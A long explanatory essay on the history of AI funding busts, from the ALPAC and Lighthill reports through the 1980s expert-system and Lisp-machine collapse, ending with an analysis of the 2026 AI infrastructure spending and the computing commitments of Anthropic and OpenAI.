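These men had some reason for confidence. In 1956 Newell, Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. Simon announced that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current position with its goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and set itself smaller goals along the way. *Allen Newell*, from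 This Could Be Important, explains that this impressed people because they had regarded reasoning as the glory of human intelligence since Aristotle. Proving theorems in logic turned out to be much easier for a computer than recognising a cup, but people thought reasoning was the hardest thing they did, so it seemed that machines that could reason would soon see, walk and talk.

The chess prediction had a weaker basis. It rested on a chess program that was also by Newell, Shaw and Simon. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who read about the program and laughed because he knew too much about chess. Newell soon turned to studying what his early programs couldn't do, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). A computer beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted.

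### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first big cut was to machine translation. During the Cold War, American agencies wanted to read Soviet science without waiting for translators. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating Russian sentences into good English. It had a vocabulary of only 250 words, and its designers had picked the sentences. The goal for the following decade was a computer that could translate any Russian technical text into English that readers couldn't tell from an American scientist's own writing.

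In 1964 the three agencies funding most machine translation research (the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation) had the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee to evaluate it. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reports that two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, and that another was an AI researcher.

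The committee's report, ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), contained a good deal of evidence:

- People who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.
- Georgetown's project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, and had to have people correct it. The result took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.
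- The Air Force's system, with human editing, cost $36 per thousand Russian words. Outside translators charged the Air Force $33, and a government translation service charged only $16 per thousand words of English.
- That service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

The committee also printed samples. In one, the guinea pigs in a paper on space biology came out as "maritime piglets". In another, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics".

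Cost mattered as much as machine translation's poor results. ALPAC found no shortage of human translators, who already did the work cheaply, and it couldn't see why the government should spend large sums on mechanising a small, badly paid trade with fewer than 5,000 workers. The committee wrote that it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need.

ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at $19.8 million over about a decade. Hutchins thinks American translation research received closer to $12 million to $13 million, because ALPAC's total also includes computer equipment, work abroad and $59,000 for the committee itself. The field therefore stood to lose between $1 million and $2 million a year. Pierce recommended spending more than that, $2.5 million to $3 million a year, on basic research into language with computers. But the public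 and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and substantial American funding for it stopped for about twenty years.

Some funding had ended before the committee reported. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended by 1964, and Georgetown had received nothing since 1963. The Air Force, the largest funder, cut its annual spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to under $0.6 million in 1962. Its spending rose to $2 million in 1964, then fell by two-thirds the next year. Other projects continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. But by the time Nelson (1967) described the report in *Science*, only a few American institutions were working on machine translation.

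The committee was right about the quality of the translations but underestimated future demand, because it considered only the American government's need to read Russian. One of the four systems it sampled was a forerunner of Systran, which the Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission bought a few years later.

### Lighthill's verdict on British AI

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for a personal view of the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers and finished in July 1972. His survey appeared early the next year with four replies.

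The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) sorted AI research by purpose. Lighthill approved of advanced automation, which aimed to do useful jobs, and of computer models of the brain and mind. He criticized the work meant to join the two into a single science. He called this work "building robots", though he included chess and language programs in it. He thought it had failed, and that without it AI wasn't really one field.

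He cited several disappointing results as evidence. Speech recognition programs could handle only tiny vocabularies. Robots needed enormous amounts of computer time to tell simple objects apart. Fifteen years after Simon and Newell's prediction, the best chess programs played at the level of a good county-club amateur. Meanwhile, ordinary control engineering had produced a system that landed airliners more reliably than pilots did.

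Lighthill also criticized researchers for their forecasts. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He replied that anyone who heard such predictions in 1972 would be wise to check how earlier ones had turned out.

### The combinatorial explosion

His main technical objection was that researchers had ignored the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at each step of a plan. It has 10 possible plans of one step and 100 of two steps. In general, the number of plans is

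nʳ

where n is the number of options at each step and r is the number of steps. A computer that checks a million plans a second needs a tenth of a second for all the five-step plans, nearly three hours for the ten-step plans and about three million years for the twenty-step plans. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only three steps further in the same time. A method that works on a table-top puzzle can therefore be useless in a real kitchen, and waiting for better hardware barely helps.

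A program can shorten the search with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that discards unpromising options without checking them. If a rule throws out eight of the ten actions at every step, only 2²⁰ twenty-step plans remain, or about a million, and the computer can check them in a second. But Lighthill pointed out that people had to supply the rules from their own knowledge of each problem. A chess program's rules were no use for stacking blocks, so progress on one task did not bring general intelligence any closer.

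Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. They were studying how to write good heuristics, he said, and nobody could yet say how far that would go. He conceded that nobody knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. This remained a problem for a long time. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions in chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human rules of thumb.

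Lighthill's forecasts have a mixed record. He was right that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge, which makes him a much better forecaster than Simon. But he also wrote that machine reading of handwriting looked completely out of reach, and banks were using it on cheques by the 1990s.

### The replies, and what Britain lost

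The four replies differed in how far they defended AI. Sutherland, who defended it most strongly, said that missing "some of the wilder forecasts" did not affect the value of what researchers had achieved, and that the best American laboratories were making faster progress than ever. But he also thought much British work was about seven years behind theirs, and he advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away.

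Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label". Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted most of the criticism but argued that AI's real value was in testing theories of how people think.

Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI group, also at Edinburgh, attacked Lighthill's methods. Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions, although the United States was doing at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight and which nobody expects to fly. The analogy is good, but it only helps a field that has a theory to test, and Michie admitted that the theory of intelligence was primitive.

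The Science Research Council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex, and large-scale funding returned only with the Alvey programme of 1983. The usual accounts give no figure for the money British laboratories lost, but the loss was probably small by American standards, since Sutherland considered £1 million a large sum for the whole field.

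Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned Lighthill's survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Edinburgh had been pressing the council to buy it an expensive American computer, and its AI researchers were quarrelling among themselves. Lighthill's more neutral explanation was that the council was getting more and more applications and wanted an outsider's view. The published survey doesn't show which explanation is right, because Lighthill left out all his comments on particular British projects.

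### The American defence agency changes its rules

The most important funder of AI was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on it than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and later also to Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Newell worked. In the 1960s the agency chose people it trusted and let them spend the money largely as they liked, without competitive review or required deliverables. Laboratories therefore had few deadlines to miss, though their results could still disappoint the agency.

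Congress ended this after many people came to worry, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required military research to serve a military purpose, and according to Haigh, a law restricting ARPA in particular followed in 1973. The agency, by then renamed DARPA, wanted to know what each project would do for the armed forces. By 1974, AI researchers found it hard to get funding. Congress would have passed the same restrictions even if Simon had never made a prediction, because the concerns behind them did not begin with AI.

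But AI researchers had made things worse for themselves. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford in the 1970s, later said they had promised DARPA too much, fallen short, and then promised even more in the next proposal because they felt unable to promise less. He said people at the agency had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

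The best-known cut was to speech research. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand spoken sentences from a limited vocabulary. It hoped pilots could use them to give commands to an aircraft by voice. Carnegie Mellon's researchers produced a system that understood speech only if the words came in certain orders. The agency felt cheated, and in the usual account it cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract in 1974.

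That account leaves out how the programme ended. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy, a system that could recognise about a thousand words. It came closest to the original goals, largely because its designers had built in knowledge of which sentences a speaker might say. The programme more or less met its written goals, but the agency had thought it was getting a system that could understand a pilot under fire, who would not keep to a fixed set of sentences.

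### Haigh's case against a first AI winter

These episodes are the main evidence for an AI winter that supposedly lasted from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks this winter never happened, though he accepts that the collapse of the late 1980s was real. He relies mainly on the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the largest American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, so it grew about 19% a year before Lighthill's survey and 23% a year after it. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

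Other evidence also suggests that interest in AI grew during the 1970s. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books that decade. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded an independent AI association in 1979.

Haigh attributes the popular memory of an AI winter to the people who lost funding. DARPA's cuts fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, and people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The cuts did not directly affect people teaching AI at smaller universities who had never had a DARPA contract.

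This is convincing evidence of interest in AI, but much weaker evidence about funding. Joining a society costs a few dollars, and a student could do it without any hope of a grant. Because so much of the funding went to three or four places, total spending could have fallen a long way while the number of people in the field kept rising. Haigh presents the figures as only a first step, and they come mostly from the United States, so they are weak evidence about Britain.

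Strictly defined, an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall. The United States had no AI winter in this sense, because interest in AI grew throughout the 1970s. Machine translation did have one, and British AI came close. The usual account treats the collapse of machine translation, the retreat in Britain and a few hard years at some elite laboratories as a single worldwide event.

### Causes and excuses

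Missed deadlines for human-level AI can't explain the funding cuts to machine translation, because none of the founders' deadlines had passed when ALPAC reported in 1966. They are a more plausible explanation for the cuts in Britain. By the time of Lighthill's survey, the deadlines had passed for Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions and for Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. But the date by which Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work was still more than a decade away, and most of Lighthill's evidence concerned narrower promises about translation, speech and robots.

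In machine translation, the failure to deliver what was promised was nearly the cause of the funding cuts. If computers had produced cheap, readable English, ALPAC's cost comparison would have favored them, and the agencies would have had good reason to keep paying. But the Air Force had cut back years before the committee gave an official reason to do so.

In Britain, the pressure to cut funding arose from an expensive and quarrelsome laboratory, and at DARPA it arose from the politics of the Vietnam War. Disappointing results then helped determine which research lost funding. Michie's group would have been much harder to attack if it had built a robot that industry wanted, and a speech system that worked in a cockpit would have easily passed DARPA's new test. DARPA kept funding AI where it could see a military use.

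The bold forecasts did some damage, because they gave Lighthill a standard that no laboratory could have met. But AI's dependence on a few government funders probably mattered more. Researchers had almost nothing to sell, so those who lost one agency's support had few other sources of funding. That changed in the 1980s, when companies began to buy AI systems.

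## The boom and collapse of the 1980s

Most of the AI that companies bought in the 1980s was in the form of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow kind of problem. Lighthill had complained that AI programs worked only when people supplied the rules from their own knowledge. The builders of expert systems accepted this and made a business of collecting rules from specialists.

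### How an expert system works

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and if-then rules, and an inference engine, which finds rules whose conditions are true and applies them. Knowledge engineers filled the knowledge base by interviewing an expert, writing rules, running test cases and going back to the expert whenever the program got one wrong.

Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive, and the program has these rules:

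- If a drive has no controller to run it, add a controller.
- If a controller has no slot, add a cabinet and put the controller in it.
- If every drive has a controller and every controller has a slot, print the assembly diagram.

At first only the rule about drives applies. It adds a controller, which has no slot, so the rule about cabinets applies next. Once every part has a place, the program prints the diagram. The programmer never specified the order of the steps and can, in principle, add a rule about printers without rewriting the others.

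The most famous expert system did this job for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold a computer called the VAX. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program, which DEC called XCON. It had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components. One rule dealt with disk drives that could connect to two controllers at once. If an order included such a drive and two suitable controllers with nothing attached, XCON connected the drive to both.

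XCON took about 800 steps to configure an order, and at each step an average of three rules could come next. A program that tried every sequence might have to go through as many as 3⁸⁰⁰, a number with 382 digits. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. XCON avoided it because its rules nearly always contained enough knowledge to determine an acceptable next step, so it rarely had to go back and try another.

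DEC's problem suited this method. Customers chose from a long list of parts, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that didn't work together. According to Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, technical editors had to check the orders, which held up the whole process, and many attempts to automate the work had failed. In late 1979 DEC tested XCON on 50 orders with an average of 90 parts each. Six experts spent one to two hours checking each result and found 12 errors in the program's knowledge. After these were corrected, XCON got all 50 orders right, using about two and a half minutes of computer time on each.

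By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC claimed savings of over $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. Other histories give $40 million over six years. Whatever the true figure, almost every textbook and magazine article about expert systems told DEC's story.

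### The rush of money

Governments joined in largely because of Japan. In 1981 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project. The goal was to build, by about 1992, computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor often called the father of expert systems, presented the project as a threat to the American economy. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Feigenbaum wanted heavy public spending on expert systems, and he had co-founded companies that sold them, including Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a study of the decade's AI companies, Phillips (1999) concludes that he meant to scare his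 readers into action and that the fears about Japan proved unfounded.

The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a DARPA programme on which the Defense Department spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The long-term aim was a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a person, but officials won over Congress by promising direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. By 1985 the agency had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Its planners assumed that existing AI methods were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

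Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, with government and industry sharing the cost. It covered expert systems, speech technology, chips and software engineering.

Private investment followed, and by 1986 the four leading American sellers of expert-system software (Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group) had raised $72 million between them from backers including General Motors, Ford and Boeing. Expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985, and analysts expected $800 million in 1990. Forecasts made in 1986 for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million, so the lowest forecast was about five times too high and the highest about thirty times. She warns that even reputable magazines disagreed widely about the industry's size, but the gap is too large for any plausible error to explain.

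Other companies sold the hardware. AI researchers liked to write in Lisp, a programming language that made it easy to build and change experimental programs, but Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers and needed a lot of memory. In the 1970s researchers at MIT designed a computer to run it. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), began selling versions in the early 1980s. LMI charged about $100,000 for each machine. The machines had windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools years before most office computers did.

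### The 1984 panel

Some researchers thought the enthusiasm had gone too far. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale (a different man from XCON's John McDermott) chaired a panel on this concern at the main American AI conference, in Austin. He described a worst case for five years later, though he thought it unlikely. In it, the military's self-driving vehicles would fail to drive, the Fifth Generation would come to nothing, every start-up would fail and big companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

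Later histories credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, or to Schank and John McDermott. The panel's transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows that both versions are wrong about who used the phrase. Besides the chairman, the speakers were Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine, Schank, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, and John McDermott. The published list of authors omits Ohlander, which may have added to the confusion. Minsky was not on the panel; Waldrop only mentioned that the two of them had been at another event that week. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, spoke from the floor, but only to encourage people to organise workshops.

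Schank thought trouble was coming. Large companies were setting up AI groups, and many of the members had read just one book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, he said, company presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and researchers would lose their funding. He also admitted that ten years earlier he had told a colleague he could solve certain problems within ten years, and that he hadn't solved them.

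John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He considered four things customers might get wrong: what the systems could do, how easy they were to build, how often projects succeeded and how often finished systems made mistakes. In each case, he argued, customers who got something useful but imperfect would become better informed rather than turn against AI.

Ohlander expected some machine makers and software companies to fail but thought the government would keep paying. When an audience member asked whether DARPA might drop its new speech research as it had in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances at "nil". Chandrasekaran predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

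Ohlander was right about the companies and wrong about his own agency's support for AI, although speech research did well. John McDermott's argument is reasonable for a customer like DEC, which had a working system, but it doesn't apply to customers who never got one.

### What it cost to keep the rules up to date

XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by the time Polit described it. New products and options required new facts and often new rules. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

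By 1989, Haigh reports, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Whether XCON had become too expensive to keep, as popular histories conclude, depends on which savings figure is right. If each person cost DEC $100,000 a year, maintenance cost about $6 million a year, far less than savings of $25 million or $40 million a year. If the savings were instead $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year, the systems barely paid for themselves.

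Most companies were worse off than DEC because they had no single problem that was as valuable to solve. They had bought expert systems to rely less on scarce experts, but then had to hire specialists in expert systems, whose wages the boom had driven up.

The systems also failed outside the cases their builders had foreseen. Mycin, a Stanford program, recommended antibiotics about as accurately as a doctor, but its rules covered only infections. Expert systems lacked the common sense that a doctor can fall back on in an odd case. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began during the boom, tried to write common sense down. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without reaching that point.

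The sellers made matters worse by offering tools instead of finished systems. Their main product was the "shell", an inference engine to which customers had to add the specialist rules. Many shells were written in Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and connecting them to existing databases took still more work. Very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into regular use, according to Phillips. Carnegie Group got 90% of its 1986 revenue from custom work, and by 1989 it had never made a profit. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge lost $6.7 million in one quarter as its sales fell 31% to $3.8 million, and that it cut 60 of its 200 staff.

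Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems, also through start-ups with academic roots, and they made companies such as Oracle rich. According to Haigh, expert systems did worse mainly because customers had trouble using them.

### How workstations undercut Lisp machines

The hardware companies had a different problem, which was that ordinary chips were doubling in power about every 18 months. A specialised computer is worth its high price only while it does its job much better than an ordinary one. If a Lisp machine ran Lisp four times as fast as a general-purpose computer, the general-purpose computer would catch up after two doublings, or three years. To stay ahead, a small company had to improve its design as fast as the whole chip industry did, with far fewer customers to pay for the work.

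Symbolics cut the price of its machines from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, partly because it was competing with Texas Instruments, which could afford to lose money on its own Lisp machines. Workstations from Sun Microsystems still cost about half as much and ran Lisp well enough for many buyers, though less comfortably.

Tech Monitor described a sudden rush by Carnegie Group and other software companies to rewrite their tools in C, a language that ran on nearly every computer. It called this a "body blow" to Symbolics, which was laying off 160 people, 17% of its workforce. Symbolics lost over $25 million in its 1987 financial year, on sales of $104 million. LMI, which had raised about $40 million from investors, filed for bankruptcy in April 1987.

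The dedicated Lisp machine market in 1986 was probably closer to $200 million than to the half billion dollars that histories often give. Phillips gives the lower figure and puts Symbolics' share at 58%, or $116 million, which is close to the company's reported sales. Symbolics brought out a new product in 1988, so the market didn't vanish within a year, contrary to those histories.

### DARPA changes course

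Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and thought the agency should back whatever technology was about to take off, which he didn't think was AI. McCorduck's history of the field describes Schwartz's cuts to AI as deep and brutal. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, says the agency's funding fell to $3 million for expert systems and below $31 million for AI and robotics in 1989–1990, though these figures don't show how much DARPA had cut.

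Schwartz's opinion was only one reason. The Reagan administration was cutting budgets, and several Strategic Computing projects had disappointed. At the end of 1987 the agency gave up on its self-driving vehicle, the programme's flagship project. It then moved its computing money towards fast numerical machines and let Strategic Computing fade away without declaring it a failure. By 1993 the programme no longer appeared in the budget.

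Japan's project also missed its goals. It ended in 1992 with research prototypes but no commercial products, and nobody had built a computer that could converse and reason like a person.

Some of the money produced useful results. Carnegie Mellon's work on self-driving vehicles, which Strategic Computing funded, became a foundation for later driverless cars. The programme also funded DART, a system used to plan military transport during the Gulf War. By one estimate, DART had saved enough by 1995 to repay everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years. But these results came too late to influence the 1987 budget decisions.

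### Broken promises or cheaper computers

Symbolics began losing money in the second half of 1986, before Schwartz took over, before DARPA abandoned its vehicle and about six years before the Fifth Generation's deadline. So the governments' missed goals didn't start the slump, though they may have deepened and prolonged it.

Cheaper computers would have ruined the Lisp machine makers even if every expert system had worked perfectly, because successful software companies would have moved to cheaper machines too. Broken promises probably made the collapse worse. According to Phillips, excitement about AI led many companies to buy a Symbolics machine without knowing what to do with it, and they had little reason to buy another.

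Cheaper computers meant that customers no longer needed a $100,000 machine to run expert-system software, but Teknowledge's sales still fell. The company partly blamed competition and pressure on prices, and cheap tools for personal computers must account for some of the decline. But a product that worked as advertised would have found more buyers as the cost of running it fell. The main cause was the gap between what customers expected and what they could get working. The choice of hardware also mattered, since Neuron Data, which built its product in standard languages from the start, did better than Teknowledge.

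DARPA cut AI funding for several reasons. Disappointing results made the field an easy target, but the budget was also shrinking, and a director who liked AI might have cut less. The cuts hurt AI companies too, because many had relied on government customers and struggled to switch to corporate ones.

Lisp machines brought in roughly $200 million in 1986, and expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985. If those figures are about right, the industry may have lost more revenue to cheaper hardware than to disappointed customers. Investors and reporters saw a Lisp machine company that lost its buyers to Sun as another failed AI company, even though its failure wasn't evidence that AI didn't work.

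The people paying for AI in the 1980s cared about narrower promises than human-level AI, such as sales, savings and military vehicles. Missed dates for human-level AI had little to do with the boom or the collapse.

### How long the winter lasted

Haigh calls the slump after 1987 the real AI winter, in contrast to the 1970s, when interest in the field kept growing. Events closely followed Drew McDermott's worst case, but Haigh slightly overstates the match when he writes that they unfolded just as McDermott described. Japan did not get out of computing, and all four leading expert-system companies still existed in some form in 1999. Carnegie Group eventually became profitable, went public in 1995 and was sold to a British buyer for $35 million in 1998.

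Accounts of the winter's length differ because they measure different things. EA Forum's *AI winter* dates it from 1987 to 1993, the year Strategic Computing ended. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that total attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. In 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Haigh's description of the period as a two-decade slump is fair on these measures.

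The collapse did not hit everyone equally. Start-ups lost their investors, and graduate students and young researchers suffered as grants became harder to get. But universities kept teaching AI, and in 1991 the main American computing societies made it one of ten subjects every computer science student should cover, though with only nine hours of lectures. In South Korea, publications and funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The slump Haigh describes was mainly American and British. According to TWiT's notes on an interview with him, AI research grew worldwide even during supposed winters.

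A lot of AI work continued under other names, as Drew McDermott had predicted. In the 1990s, companies sold rule-based automation as "business logic". IBM's speech researchers had never called their work AI. They trained statistical models on huge amounts of text instead of writing grammar rules, and by the end of the 1990s the same approach let personal computers take dictation.

Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following an expert's rules, did best. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential method for training networks with several layers, and in 1996 a commercial machine began using such networks to read cheques. Most of this research took place outside the leading AI laboratories, and researchers usually called it machine learning, partly because "artificial intelligence" had a bad name after the winter. In 2012 Hinton and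 two students used a neural network to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and investors returned to the field.

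## Whether a missed date would cut off funding today

A missed date for AGI probably wouldn't cut off funding by itself, but revenue that arrived a year late could, even if AI kept improving. In the mid-1980s, Lisp machines and expert systems brought in a few hundred million dollars a year. Four technology companies alone plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres for AI. A disappointment could destroy far more money than the last one, but the companies investing today are much richer than the backers of Symbolics or Teknowledge and have many more customers.

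### Who is paying

*Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis by the German investment site Aktiencheck, collects technology companies' own investment plans for 2026. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $140 billion. Investors call these four hyperscalers because they run data centres on a very large scale. Oracle, SpaceX and two smaller companies that rent out AI chips, CoreWeave and Nebius, plan to invest another $243 billion between them.

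Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of their profits from advertising, shopping and software, but that is becoming harder. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. In the third quarter Meta for the first time invested more than its operations brought in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the hyperscalers could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

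Hyperscalers are borrowing to fill the gap. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice last year's total (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It also estimates that they owe more than $4 trillion, counting commitments such as leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt in their accounts.

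But they can carry a lot of debt. Seven large technology companies, including these four, made a combined net profit of $141.6 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year, and the company has $578 billion in unfilled cloud orders. The hyperscalers can also cut their spending. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reported in July that data-centre companies had indicated they might slow spending if they needed to.

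The orders are less reassuring than they look because a few young AI companies placed many of them. Anthropic has committed to spend about $110 billion with Amazon. If Amazon's order book includes all of that, Anthropic accounts for nearly a fifth of the total.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion annualized. In the same filing, it disclosed spending commitments of $895.4 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate.

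Only $70 billion of it falls due within twelve months, which current revenue would almost cover. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) adds that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Its operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. So Anthropic is in no immediate danger, and any trouble would come from the bills for 2028 and later.

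Those bills may be larger or smaller than the headline figure. Anthropic also plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and over $20 billion with the chip maker AMD, but the total excludes both amounts because the contracts don't fix a sum. Some of the commitments can be ended early. Under a contract with SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site InterCapital.

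OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last about three years at the third quarter's rate of loss, but the commitments will raise its costs.

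Some suppliers are also funding their customers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025. In April 2026 it promised up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, of which the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says that Nvidia is similarly backing huge loans for OpenAI, and that OpenAI will buy Nvidia's chips in return.

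If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it renting Amazon's computers, Amazon's sales rise by $5 billion although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. Amazon gets Anthropic shares for its money, so this is a real investment. But if Anthropic's customers disappear, Amazon loses Anthropic's orders and the value of those shares at the same time.

Even if Amazon invests everything it has offered, its $33 billion would cover less than a third of what Anthropic has committed to Amazon. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

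### The cost of being a year early

A data centre takes a year or two to build, so an AI company has to order computing power before it knows how many customers it will have. Take a company with Anthropic's $68 billion a year in revenue. It expects revenue to triple every year, which would give it

$68 billion × 3² = $612 billion

in two years. It signs contracts that will cost 60% of that, or $367 billion, in that year. Then revenue only doubles each year. It reaches $272 billion, and the company is $95 billion short before it has paid a single employee.

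| What happens to revenue | Revenue in two years | Left after the $367 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year, as planned | $612 billion | $245 billion |
| Doubles every year | $272 billion | −$95 billion |
| Stays flat for a year, then triples every year | $204 billion | −$163 billion |

In the last and most instructive row, the company was right about how fast its revenue could grow and wrong only about when the growth would start. It has the $612 billion it planned for exactly one year after the bill falls due. It survives until then only if someone lends it $163 billion, and it has to ask for the loan just after its growth has fallen short of expectations.

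Dario Amodei described the same danger on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year. On that trend it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power for the end of 2027 and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed him to buy more, he replied that "if you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves". Fortune (2026) also reported the main calculation.

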